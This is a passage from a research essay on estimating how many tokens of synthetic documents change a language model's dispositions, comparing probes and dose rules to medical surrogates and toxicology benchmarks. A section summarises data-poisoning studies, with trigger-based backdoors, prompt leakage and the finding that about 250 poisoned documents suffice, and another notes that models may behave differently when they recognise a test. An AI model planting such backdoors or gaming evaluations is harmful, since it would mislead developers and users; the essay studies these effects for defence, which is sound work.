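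The argument also requires the acts in the test to resemble the ones that matter. After post-training, OpenAI's models differed on multiple-choice questions but not on agentic tests, so "after post-training" doesn't fully specify the endpoint. The strength of the temptation matters too. In the main Dispatch tests, the Charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew on average. Baines and colleagues also tested GLM-4.5-Air models trained on Charter documents at several fixed price ratios. After agreement-only examples, the models followed the Charter about equally often at every ratio. After the 2% Coin examples, they followed it much less often as the ratio rose. A test with small price differences would therefore make the documents look more resistant to conflicting examples than they are.

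### Objections and replies

A budget measured after post-training depends on the recipe used, so another developer can't simply reuse it. In Dispatch, the budget was about 9 million tokens, but after a change to 164 examples, no tested dose was enough. Baines and colleagues also used only a tenth of the tokens in the full Olmo 3 post-training for their instruction training, so their budgets may not hold for a full pipeline. A budget measured on the base model is the same for every recipe, but only because it leaves out post-training, which causes the differences. A developer can measure the budget after its own post-training, and researchers who publish budgets for others can test several recipes and recommend the largest budget.

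Some people use base models as they are or fine-tune them on their own data. For direct users, the base model is the deployed model, so the argument supports sampling its behaviour before post-training, rather than giving it a quiz. A developer who releases both a base model and an assistant needs a budget for each, and can't know how other people will fine-tune the base model.

Small models can't carry out long tasks with tools, so it is hard to pilot the acts that matter most. Tice and colleagues wrote questions that didn't require advanced capabilities, which made the test suitable for a 6.9-billion-parameter model but very different from agentic work. A reasonable compromise is the shortest act that still requires the disposition, such as summarising one ledger that contains an error. The control has to be able to write a summary, or a low score could reflect a lack of ability. The team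 would then need to repeat the test on a larger model and a longer task before relying on the budget.

A model may also act differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about AI safety might make a model better at noticing tests without making it better aligned. This worry is particularly serious because some of these documents are about tests. One example OpenAI published is a news feature about a controlled study of how an AI monitor handles a security flaw.

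Test awareness can also affect a likelihood probe, because a multiple-choice question looks more like a test than a company's ledger does. Comparing a model trained on aligned documents with one trained on misaligned documents helps, since both corpora describe the same kinds of situation. If the two corpora raise test awareness equally, and awareness affects both models' behaviour in the same way, it can't explain a difference between them. Tests built from real conversations should also be harder to recognise.

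Finally, a team can test only a limited number of doses because every model must be post-trained. If the effect rises steadily with dose, the team can repeatedly test the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. Starting from a range of 1 million to 1 billion tokens, four such tests narrow the budget to within a factor of about 1.5. Each test requires a treated model and a control. The search can fail if the effect falls again at higher doses, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' sweep, and one noisy result can send it in the wrong direction. The team could use less compute by showing that an early measurement can stand in for the later one, a problem medical researchers have worked on for decades.

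### What medicine requires of a surrogate

Blood pressure is a reliable surrogate endpoint. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, explains that lowering high blood pressure brings a patient no immediate benefit, but that trials have shown that doing so reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. Trials of new blood-pressure drugs therefore only have to show that the drugs lower blood pressure.

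A drug can improve a surrogate endpoint and still increase deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats would prevent deaths among 1,498 heart attack survivors who often had such beats. The drugs suppressed the beats, but according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial ended early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of dying. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a similar case, in which a drug for severe sepsis improved recovery from shock at 72 hours but increased mortality.

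Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe the formal standard that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Under this standard, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists:

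1. The treatment affects the outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome, it requires

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Two patients with the same surrogate value must have the same prospects, whether or not they took the drug. Correlation between S and T doesn't guarantee this.

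For the bookkeeping documents, Z is whether a model was trained on them, S is the model's log-odds on a probe before post-training, and T is how often the finished assistant reports errors. The invented results below come from three base models, each with a control and a treated version.

| Base model | Control: probe score | Control: reports | Treated: probe score | Treated: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
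| A | −2 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| B | −1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| C | 0 | 30% | 2 | 30% |

The probe predicts the reports perfectly among the controls and among the treated models, and the correlation across all six models is 0.63. But the documents raised every probe score by 2 and produced no extra reports. Of the two models with a probe score of 0, the control reports 30% of errors and the treated model reports 10%, so the probe fails Prentice's last condition. This could happen if the documents only made certain wording more familiar.

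Dispatch reports a real failure of the same kind, in which the early measurement was sampled choices. The models trained with worked cases and those trained without them scored the same before elicitation but very differently after it.

Prentice's standard may be too strict for practical use. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a single trial usually lacks the statistical power to confirm that a surrogate captures the full effect. A small study can also accept a bad surrogate, because it may miss the treatment effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, adds that the definition may have made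 people too pessimistic about finding any good surrogate.

According to Weir and Taylor, many researchers now combine data from several trials to test whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. The researchers measure each association with an R², which is 1 if the surrogate predicts perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help. British guidance that Weir and Taylor quote warns against relying only on the association among patients, especially when it comes from a single trial.

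### How to validate a likelihood probe

For language models, the equivalent of a trial is one corpus at one dose, compared with its control. Let α be the effect on the probe before post-training and β the effect on the finished assistant. A probe is useful if α predicts β for untested corpora.

The rates published by Tice and colleagues allow a rough version of this analysis, which they didn't run themselves. Their base-model scores appear to be probabilities of the answer letters, which makes them close to a likelihood probe. The outcome is the assistants' choices on the same questions, which is weaker than a test of realistic actions. Each number is the reduction in misaligned choices, in percentage points, compared with the unfiltered model.

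| Documents and placement | Base model (α) | Assistant, no system prompt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, throughout | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| Aligned, second stage only | 38.7 | 10.7 |
| Aligned, continued pretraining | 43.8 | 19.7 |
| Misaligned, throughout | −6.1 | 8.0 |
| Misaligned, second stage only | −22.5 | −9.7 |
| Misaligned, continued pretraining | −28.8 | −10.8 |

A straight line through these six pairs has an R² of 0.84, but most of the fit comes from the contrast between aligned and misaligned documents. Among the three aligned versions, the one with the smallest effect on the base model had the largest effect on the assistant. A researcher who screens corpora will mostly be comparing well-meant ones, and for that comparison, 0.84 greatly overstates how well the effect on the base model predicts the effect on the assistant.

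A more practical measure is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify concluding that the outcome will improve too. For these six pairs, the 95% prediction interval for β lies entirely above zero only when α is greater than about 45 points. The unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time, so no corpus could reduce that rate by enough. Even with a high R², six models are too few to justify relying on the probe. The calculation is rough because all six effects share one control and each comes from a single training run.

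A proper validation might use 30 corpora with a wide range of effects. Some should contain worked cases and others only descriptions, and the doses should range from negligible to ample. Some should be neutral documents that repeat the probe's phrases. The team would measure α for every corpus, post-train all the models and their controls, and measure β on the acts that matter. It would then fit a line relating β to α on 20 corpora and check how well the line predicts β for the other 10.

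Suppose the line is β = −2 + 10α, where α is the probe effect in log-odds and β is the improvement in points, and 95% of new corpora fall within 9 points of it. The surrogate threshold effect is then 1.1 log-odds, because −2 + 11 − 9 = 0. A developer who needs an improvement of at least 10 points would need a probe effect of at least 2.1.

This takes much more post-training than estimating one budget, so it makes sense only for a team that will use the probe many times. The result would also apply only to similar documents, models and post-training. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises how doctors extended the heart trial's findings to conditions it hadn't studied. A probe validated on assistants trained with supervised fine-tuning could similarly mislead a team that later used reinforcement learning.

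### The smallest harmful dose

Setting a limit on harmful text is closer to a problem in toxicology, where regulators look for the lowest dose that does damage. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its limits on the "critical effect". EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* defines this as the first adverse effect, or its known precursor, to occur in the most sensitive species as the dose increases.

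An early change therefore counts as a critical effect only if it is harmful or is known to lead to harm. The EPA notes that not all effects seen in laboratory studies are adverse, and that experts must judge which ones are. A rise in a probe's score would not be a critical effect if it happened because a phrase had become familiar, but it would be if it reliably came before a rise in harmful behaviour. When nobody knows which kind of rise it is, a cautious developer can treat it as a reason to test more thoroughly at that dose.

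Toxicologists have traditionally based limits on the highest tested dose that showed no evidence of harm. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) criticises this practice because the figure depends on which doses the researchers chose to test, and because studies with few animals tend to miss small effects and so give higher figures. A weak study can therefore make a substance look safer than it is. Testing a model with only 100 samples has the same drawback.

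Their guidance, written for the European Food Safety Authority, recommends the benchmark dose instead. Researchers choose a small but meaningful change from the control group, called the benchmark response. They then fit a curve to the results at all doses and find the dose at which the curve reaches that change. The EPA usually uses the dose at which 5–10% of the study population would respond. The equivalent for disposition change is essentially a token budget with a low threshold, estimated from a fitted curve.

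Regulators then take the lower end of the uncertainty range around the benchmark dose and apply safety margins for gaps in the evidence. Suppose the range for a 5-point change in the bookkeeper is 20 million to 60 million tokens. Someone limiting text about hiding errors should set the limit below 20 million tokens. If the curve for reporting errors is the same, a developer who wants to teach a model to report them should plan for at least 60 million.

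### Thresholds from data poisoning

Some of the best evidence about small doses comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a model's training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. They tested four attack aims in separate models, with planted text making up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens.

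| Aim of the planted text | Measurable effect after post-training? | Smallest dose known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish after a trigger phrase | Yes | About 1 million tokens |
| Repeat a private prompt after a trigger phrase | Yes | About 100 million tokens |
| Favour certain products or false facts, with no trigger | Yes | About 100 million tokens |
| Comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase | No | None found |

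Zhang and colleagues tried smaller doses only for gibberish, so the other two effects might also need far fewer than 100 million tokens. They also used different endpoints for different aims, comparing the probabilities of two written answers for products and facts, and examining generated text for the others.

The result for harmful requests depends on what counts as an adverse effect. A safety classifier detected no consistent increase in unsafe replies, but the trigger changed the models' output drastically, often making it incoherent. If any large change in behaviour had counted, the same dose would have been enough. Most of the attacks were hard to measure before post-training because the planted text imitated conversations with an assistant, so an earlier endpoint is not always more sensitive.

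In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more ordinary data. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

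This makes percentages a poor way to set a limit. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, even a limit of 0.001% allows 10 million tokens of harmful text, about 24 times the dose that was enough in these experiments.

Souly and colleagues measured the effect before post-training and did not test whether post-training would remove it. In another experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. They compared three versions that mixed in the planted text differently. All three began with a success rate of nearly 100%, but the rates fell at different speeds, and one that fell faster at first was later higher than another. The success rate before the clean training was therefore a poor predictor of how well the behavior would persist.

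Most of these habits are narrow and depend on a trigger, so 250 documents is not an estimate of the dose needed for a general disposition. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Favouring certain products is closer to a disposition because it needs no trigger, but its minimum dose is unknown. Still, the results are a good reason to test small doses. The smallest dose in Dispatch was 1 million tokens, more than twice as many as the 250 documents contained.

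### Where the comparison with toxicology fails

More and colleagues note that the benchmark-dose method assumes the response keeps moving in one direction as the dose increases, but O'Brien and colleagues' sweep showed that training doesn't always work like this. If a harmful effect can also appear, fade and return, a developer can't use the smallest harmful dose to predict what will happen at larger ones, and a curve that can only rise will fit the data badly.

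Tokens are also a less consistent unit than milligrams. A milligram of a pure substance is the same in every laboratory, but a model can learn different things from two corpora of equal size, even when the same procedure generated both. Toxicologists often adjust doses for body weight, but Souly and colleagues found that models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters needed almost the same dose. Scaling by parameter count would have predicted a dose about 22 times as large for the bigger model.

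Ordinary toxicity studies have no close equivalent to post-training, which changes the model after the exposure. If a developer controls every later stage of training, it can base the budget on the finished assistant. If other people will fine-tune the model, it is safer to measure before and after post-training and use the lower budget.

Toxicity studies also expose a group of animals to each dose, which lets researchers estimate how much individuals vary. Most disposition experiments use only one model at each dose, so researchers can't properly estimate the uncertainty range that regulators use to set a limit.

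## How to compute and report a budget so that studies can be compared

Two teams can test the same models with the same questions and still publish different budgets, because they count tokens differently or use different threshold rules. Retraining the models may also change either team's number. Readers can allow for these differences if the teams publish enough detail, most of which fits in a short table.

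### Units of dose

"Fifty million tokens" can refer to different amounts of text. Baines and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B at most fifty million tokens of documents in Dispatch, which converts into other units as follows.

| Unit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Distinct document tokens | 12.5 million |
| Distinct documents | About 12,500 |
| Passes through each document | 4 |
| Document tokens trained on (the dose) | 50 million |
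| Replay tokens | 50 million |
| All tokens at this stage | 100 million |
| Documents' share of the mixture | 50% |
| Weight updates | About 380 |
| Document tokens per thousand parameters | About 4 |

A team that wants to write similar documents needs the number of distinct tokens, while the total of 100 million tokens determines the computing time. The number of documents also matters, because Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes. A second pass over a document may teach less than a new document would, but the Dispatch experiment can't show how much less because every dose used four passes.

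Confusing these units can cause large errors. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) continued the pretraining of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on a billion tokens. In one version, synthetic documents replaced one in every 33 rows of training text, and the paper reports a clear change by 50 million tokens. That figure counts all the text, of which only about 1.5 million tokens were synthetic documents. Anyone who compared it directly with the 50 million from Dispatch would overstate the dose by a factor of 33.

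A larger dose often contains more varied text as well as more of it. In Dispatch, each larger set of documents begins with the next smaller set and adds to it. Even the smallest set covers all 24 assigned Charter topics, but the Charter documents do not include every document type, such as memos and incident reports, until there are 12.5 million distinct tokens (the 50-million-token dose). Some of the gain at that dose could therefore come from variety.

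How far training moves the weights depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as the number of tokens. With AdamW, the training algorithm in Dispatch, each update changes a weight by very roughly the learning rate. The peak rate was 0.00001 in Dispatch and 0.0005 in the SmolLM2 experiment, 50 times as high. Batch size matters because smaller batches give more updates from the same text. Dispatch used 262,144 tokens per update, so its smallest dose, 1 million tokens plus replay, lasted about eight updates.

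Studies should also state whether training changed all the weights or only small add-on matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), because a budget from one method may not hold for the other. The animal-compassion study used LoRA. Baines and colleagues used it for elicitation fine-tuning but not for training on the documents.

Model size needs its own entry because there seems to be no simple way to convert a budget from one size to another. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their quarantine method on a 120-billion-parameter model and then tried it on two others from the same family. It did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it clearly reduced broader misalignment but had little effect on risky advice. For Python 4, Baines and colleagues tested two ways of setting the budget instead of relying on one. One set of models received 10 million distinct tokens regardless of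 size, and another received a number proportional to parameter count, from 5.4 million for the smallest model to 49.5 million for the largest.

### Four threshold rules

Suppose a finished bookkeeping assistant reports errors in 22% of its summaries without the documents, and its true rates with them are as follows.

| Dose (tokens) | Rate of reports | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 26% | 4 |
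| 4 million | 30% | 8 |
| 16 million | 39% | 17 |
| 64 million | 48% | 26 |
| 256 million | 52% | 30 |

The next table applies four rules to this curve. The first three budgets come from interpolation on a logarithmic scale, as in Dispatch. The last rule uses the first tested dose at which the study has at least an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

| Rule | Budget |
|---|---|
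| The rate reaches 50% | 128 million |
| The rate is 20 points above the control | About 25 million |
| The effect is half of its maximum | About 12 million |
| The effect is detectable with 100 samples per model | 64 million |
| The effect is detectable with 500 samples per model | 4 million |
| The effect is detectable with 3,000 samples per model | At most 1 million |

A fixed target rate suits a developer who needs an assistant that reports at least half of all errors. It is a poor measure of the documents' effect, because it includes whatever the model already did without them. After the 2% Charter examples in Dispatch, every Gemma 3 12B control picked the Charter's crew at least 65% of the time, so a 50% rule would give a budget of zero tokens.

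The Dispatch budgets require a fixed gap over the control because this measures what the documents add. Researchers still have to choose the size of the gap, and the rule stops working when the control already scores near the top of the scale, as it did after the 100% Charter examples.

Half of the maximal effect is a useful endpoint for comparing how quickly different measurements respond, even when one is in log-odds and the other in percentage points, because each curve is compared with its own maximum. But that maximum depends on the largest dose tested. If testing had stopped at 16 million tokens, the maximum would have been 17 points, and the budget would have been about 4 million tokens instead of 12 million. A half-maximal budget also doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter, since even documents that never add more than 2 points have one.

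The first detectable effect is tempting because nobody has to choose a number of points, but the number of samples makes the choice instead. Let p₀ be the control's rate, p₁ the treated model's rate and n the number of samples from each. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable difference is roughly

p₁ − p₀ = 2.8 × √([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n).

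If the starting rate is 22%, a study with 100 samples per model can detect a rise of about 18 percentage points, one with 500 samples can detect about 8, and one with 3,000 about 3. A team that collects more data will therefore report a smaller budget for the same models. Chance also affects the reported budget. With 100 samples per model, a team has about a 25% chance of a significant result at 4 million tokens and a 76% chance at 16 million, so three equally careful teams could report budgets of 4, 16 and 64 million tokens.

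For a beneficial change, a fixed gap is the best default, and the team should publish the full curve so that readers can apply another rule. The benchmark dose, used for harmful text, applies the same rule with a small gap. In both cases, the team should choose the gap before seeing the results so that it can't pick the one that makes its documents look best.

### Why another training run is worth more than extra samples

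The formula for detectable differences covers only sampling error, and the variation between training runs can be much larger.

Dispatch gives a rough idea of how much controls vary. After agreement-only elicitation, the four Gemma 3 12B controls picked the Charter's crew 21%, 29%, 18% and 22% of the time, a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. With 3,000 decisions per model, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

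The four controls trained on between 2 million and 100 million tokens of replay data, so they were not exact repeats. Some of the spread could come from that extra training, although the rates don't rise or fall steadily with it. The 3,000 decisions are also not fully independent, because some dockets contain two trading runs, so one answer supplies two decisions. Even if every docket had two runs and the paired decisions always agreed, the sampling error would be only about 1.1 points.

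Four values also give an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation: the usual 95% interval around 4.7 points runs from about 3 to 17. The Gemma 3 27B controls varied more, at 40%, 32%, 26% and 43%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. It would therefore be unwise to treat 4.7 as a constant for other experiments, but imprecision is unlikely to explain the difference between 4.7 and 0.8.

For k training runs in each arm, with n samples per run, the standard error of the measured effect is

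√(2 × [σ² + p(1 − p)/n] / k),

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and p is the rate. This assumes that treated models vary as much as controls and have a similar rate. Once sampling error is removed, the 12B controls give a σ of about 4.6 points.

| Training runs per arm | Samples per run | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 30,000 | 6.5 points |
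| 3 | 1,000 | 3.9 points |

Drawing ten times as many samples from the same two models hardly reduces the error. Splitting the original 3,000 samples among three runs reduces it by about 40%, but requires three times as much training. With this much variation, a team would need about five runs per arm for a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and about three for a 20-point effect.

An error bar is useful only if the study states what varied. In the main supervised experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the error bars come from five versions of the risky-advice data, such as one in German and one in capital letters. They show how much the result depends on the version of the fine-tuning data, not how much it would change with a new run on the quarantine documents. Baines and colleagues repeated the elicitation fine-tuning five times from a single model trained on 16 million tokens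 of Charter documents, so their repeats measure variation from the last stage only. To estimate a budget for documents, a study also needs to repeat the training on those documents.

### Budgets known only as bounds

Several of the Dispatch budgets are only bounds, because the smallest tested dose already passed the threshold or the largest still failed to reach it. The SmolLM2 experiment, which measured both probabilities and generated text, is another example. Its budgets are for an ability and not a disposition, because it concerns in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt. Each prompt defines word endings in an invented language. In one example, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many, and the prompt includes "zud-or-um" for "big one zud". The model then has to supply the word for "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while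 copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

Yang and colleagues set two thresholds before the analysis:

- On the probability side, the copied answer's share of the two answers' combined probability had to be 55% or less. The model's preference also had to depend more on the word "many" in the request than on the ending in the nearest example.
- On the generation side, the model had to write the correct form exactly in at least 15% of cases. It also had to rank that form first among four candidates in at least half of them.

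The model passed both thresholds at the first of 21 checkpoints, after 50.3 million tokens of training text. By then the copied answer's share had fallen from 82% to near zero, and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time. By the end of the run that figure had risen to 99%, compared with about 1% for a model trained only on ordinary text. Both budgets are therefore at most 1.5 million intervention tokens, and the experiment can't show which is smaller.

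The two budgets appeared equal partly because the generation threshold was easy to pass. A stricter threshold would separate them. If the model had to write the correct form 90% of the time, the budget would be more than 1.5 million tokens and at most about 30 million, the amount in the whole run. If the copied answer's share had to fall to 10%, the budget would still be at most 1.5 million.

The other remedy is to evaluate earlier checkpoints. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task and expected what controls its answer to change at least 250 steps before accuracy rose. Both changes had already happened by the first evaluation, at step 250. When they evaluated every 10 steps, accuracy rose above chance at step 10 or 20 and control changed at step 20, so control did not change first as they had predicted. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a checkpoint after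 every update would distinguish doses only 64,000 intervention tokens apart.

A tie at the first checkpoint can also make two sets of documents look equally effective. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller SmolLM2-360M on two versions. In one, the combinations requested for practice had not been shown in the documents. In the other, each had already appeared with another word. Both versions passed at the first checkpoint, so either could have needed fewer tokens. The final results were also similar but varied between runs. The model wrote the correct form 71% and 84% of the time in two runs with the first version, and 65% and 77% in two runs with the second. With a 75% threshold, each version would have passed in one run and failed in the other.

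When Yang and colleagues instead replaced the same share of text with real passages that define a term and later use it, SmolLM2-1.7B passed neither threshold in a billion tokens. If a budget exists for those passages, it is above 30 million intervention tokens.

Fitting a curve can give a more precise estimate when the data lie on both sides of the threshold. Yang and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of released checkpoints and resampled the test questions to get intervals. For OLMo-2-7B, they estimated that accuracy with four candidates exceeded chance at 1.46 trillion pretraining tokens (interval 1.27 to 1.68 trillion). The model did not write the correct form in 15% of cases until about 3.6 trillion. With new questions from the same generator, the four-candidate estimate rose to 1.79 trillion, outside the first interval, so even a fitted estimate should be checked on a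 second set of questions.

Extending a curve beyond the data is riskier. The fitted curve for OLMo-2-13B reaches 15% correct writing at 8.4 trillion tokens, but the observed run ended at about 5 trillion, so it is safer to report "more than 5 trillion".

Bounds can still support comparisons. A budget of at most 1 million tokens is at least 50 times smaller than one above 50 million. But budgets of at most 1 million and at most 1.5 million can't be ranked, and an average that treats either bound as an exact value will be wrong.

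### Checkpoints and completed runs

The SmolLM2 doses are checkpoints from one training run, while Dispatch used a separate model for each dose. Saving checkpoints takes little extra compute, but a model partway through a long run may differ from one whose training ended at the same dose.

One reason is the learning rate, which most training schedules lower towards the end. In Dispatch it followed a smooth curve down to a tenth of its peak. At a checkpoint 5% of the way through such a run, the rate is still about 99% of the peak. A separate run that ended at the same dose would have gone through the whole decline, averaging about 55% of the peak. The checkpoint's weights could have moved nearly twice as far on the same documents, without the small final updates that usually let a model settle, so the effect could be larger or smaller than the separate run's.

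A later training stage can matter a lot, as it did for the released OLMo-2-7B. At the end of the first pretraining stage, at 3.9 trillion tokens, the model ranked the correct form first in 53% of the invented-language questions. After 5 billion more tokens in the next stage, only about 0.1% more text, it did so in 64%. The data mixture also changed, so Yang and colleagues can't attribute the gain to any one cause, but a curve through the first-stage checkpoints would not have predicted it.

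Checkpoints from one run also share a training history, so if the documents happen to come in a favourable order, every later checkpoint may benefit. The curve can then look smooth even though a second run would give a different one. Separate runs show some of this variation as scatter, as the Dispatch controls do. A sensible compromise is to find the approximate crossing with closely spaced checkpoints, then train several complete runs just below and above it.

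### A reporting table

The table below contains the details needed to interpret one budget. It describes Gemma 3 12B in Dispatch after agreement-only elicitation.

| Item | Entry for Dispatch |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | Share of 3,000 generated assignments that name the Charter's crew when the two rules disagree |
| Training stage | After the documents, instruction training and elicitation fine-tuning |
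| Distance of the test | Same task as the documents, with prompt layouts absent from fine-tuning and crew names absent from the documents. Only Charter clauses that the fine-tuning exercised |
| Scoring | The named crew must match; an unreadable answer counts as a failure (2% or fewer) |
| Control | A separate model for each dose, with the same total tokens, all replay |
| Dose | 1, 5, 19 and 50 million document tokens in four passes, with equal replay |
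| Document training | All weights, peak learning rate 0.00001, 262,144 tokens per update, a complete schedule for each dose |
| Full curve | Effects of −3, 10, 31 and 43 points |
| Threshold rule and budget | None in the paper; 20 points above the control gives about 9 million tokens |
| Interval | None for the budget; roughly 3 million to 22 million from the variation between controls |
| Training runs | One per dose in each arm |
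| Post-training recipe | 100 million tokens of Olmo 3 instruction data, then two passes over 8,192 examples with LoRA; no reinforcement learning |

The interval is rough. With a standard error of 6.6 points, a measured effect could easily be 13 points too high or too low. Moving the whole curve down by 13 points puts the 20-point crossing at about 22 million tokens, and moving it up by the same amount puts the crossing at about 3 million. A better interval would need repeated runs at each dose.

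Some missing entries are easy to fill in later. If a study published its full curve, a reader can apply a new threshold in minutes. If it released the trained models, another team can draw more samples, change the scoring, try a more distant test or measure the probabilities of the two crews in Dispatch. If it also released the checkpoints from before post-training, the team can try another post-training recipe. O'Brien and colleagues link to a public collection of artefacts from their experiments, which should make at least some of these checks possible.

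Other gaps require new training, because more samples from an existing model can't replace a missing run or show what happens below the smallest dose. The baseline in O'Brien and colleagues' dose experiment had none of the custom document training, so it also lacked the replay tokens that the treated models received, and a matched control would need its own run.

Releasing code and training details can make new runs practical even without the weights. Yang and colleagues did not release their fine-tuned models, but they published the code and the results for each question, and others can regenerate the models from the stated base versions and random seeds. All their experiments together took about 320 hours on single H100 processors. Others could run their test at doses below 1.5 million tokens. If a study omits the number of passes or the replay share, and releases neither data nor code,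 readers cannot recover its dose.

Even with complete tables, the 9 million tokens in Dispatch could not be compared with the bound of 1.5 million for SmolLM2. The Dispatch figure concerns a choice between two rules after post-training, while the SmolLM2 figure concerns an ability measured before post-training. A useful comparison would train copies of the same base model on each set of documents, give them the same later training, and use the same test and scoring.
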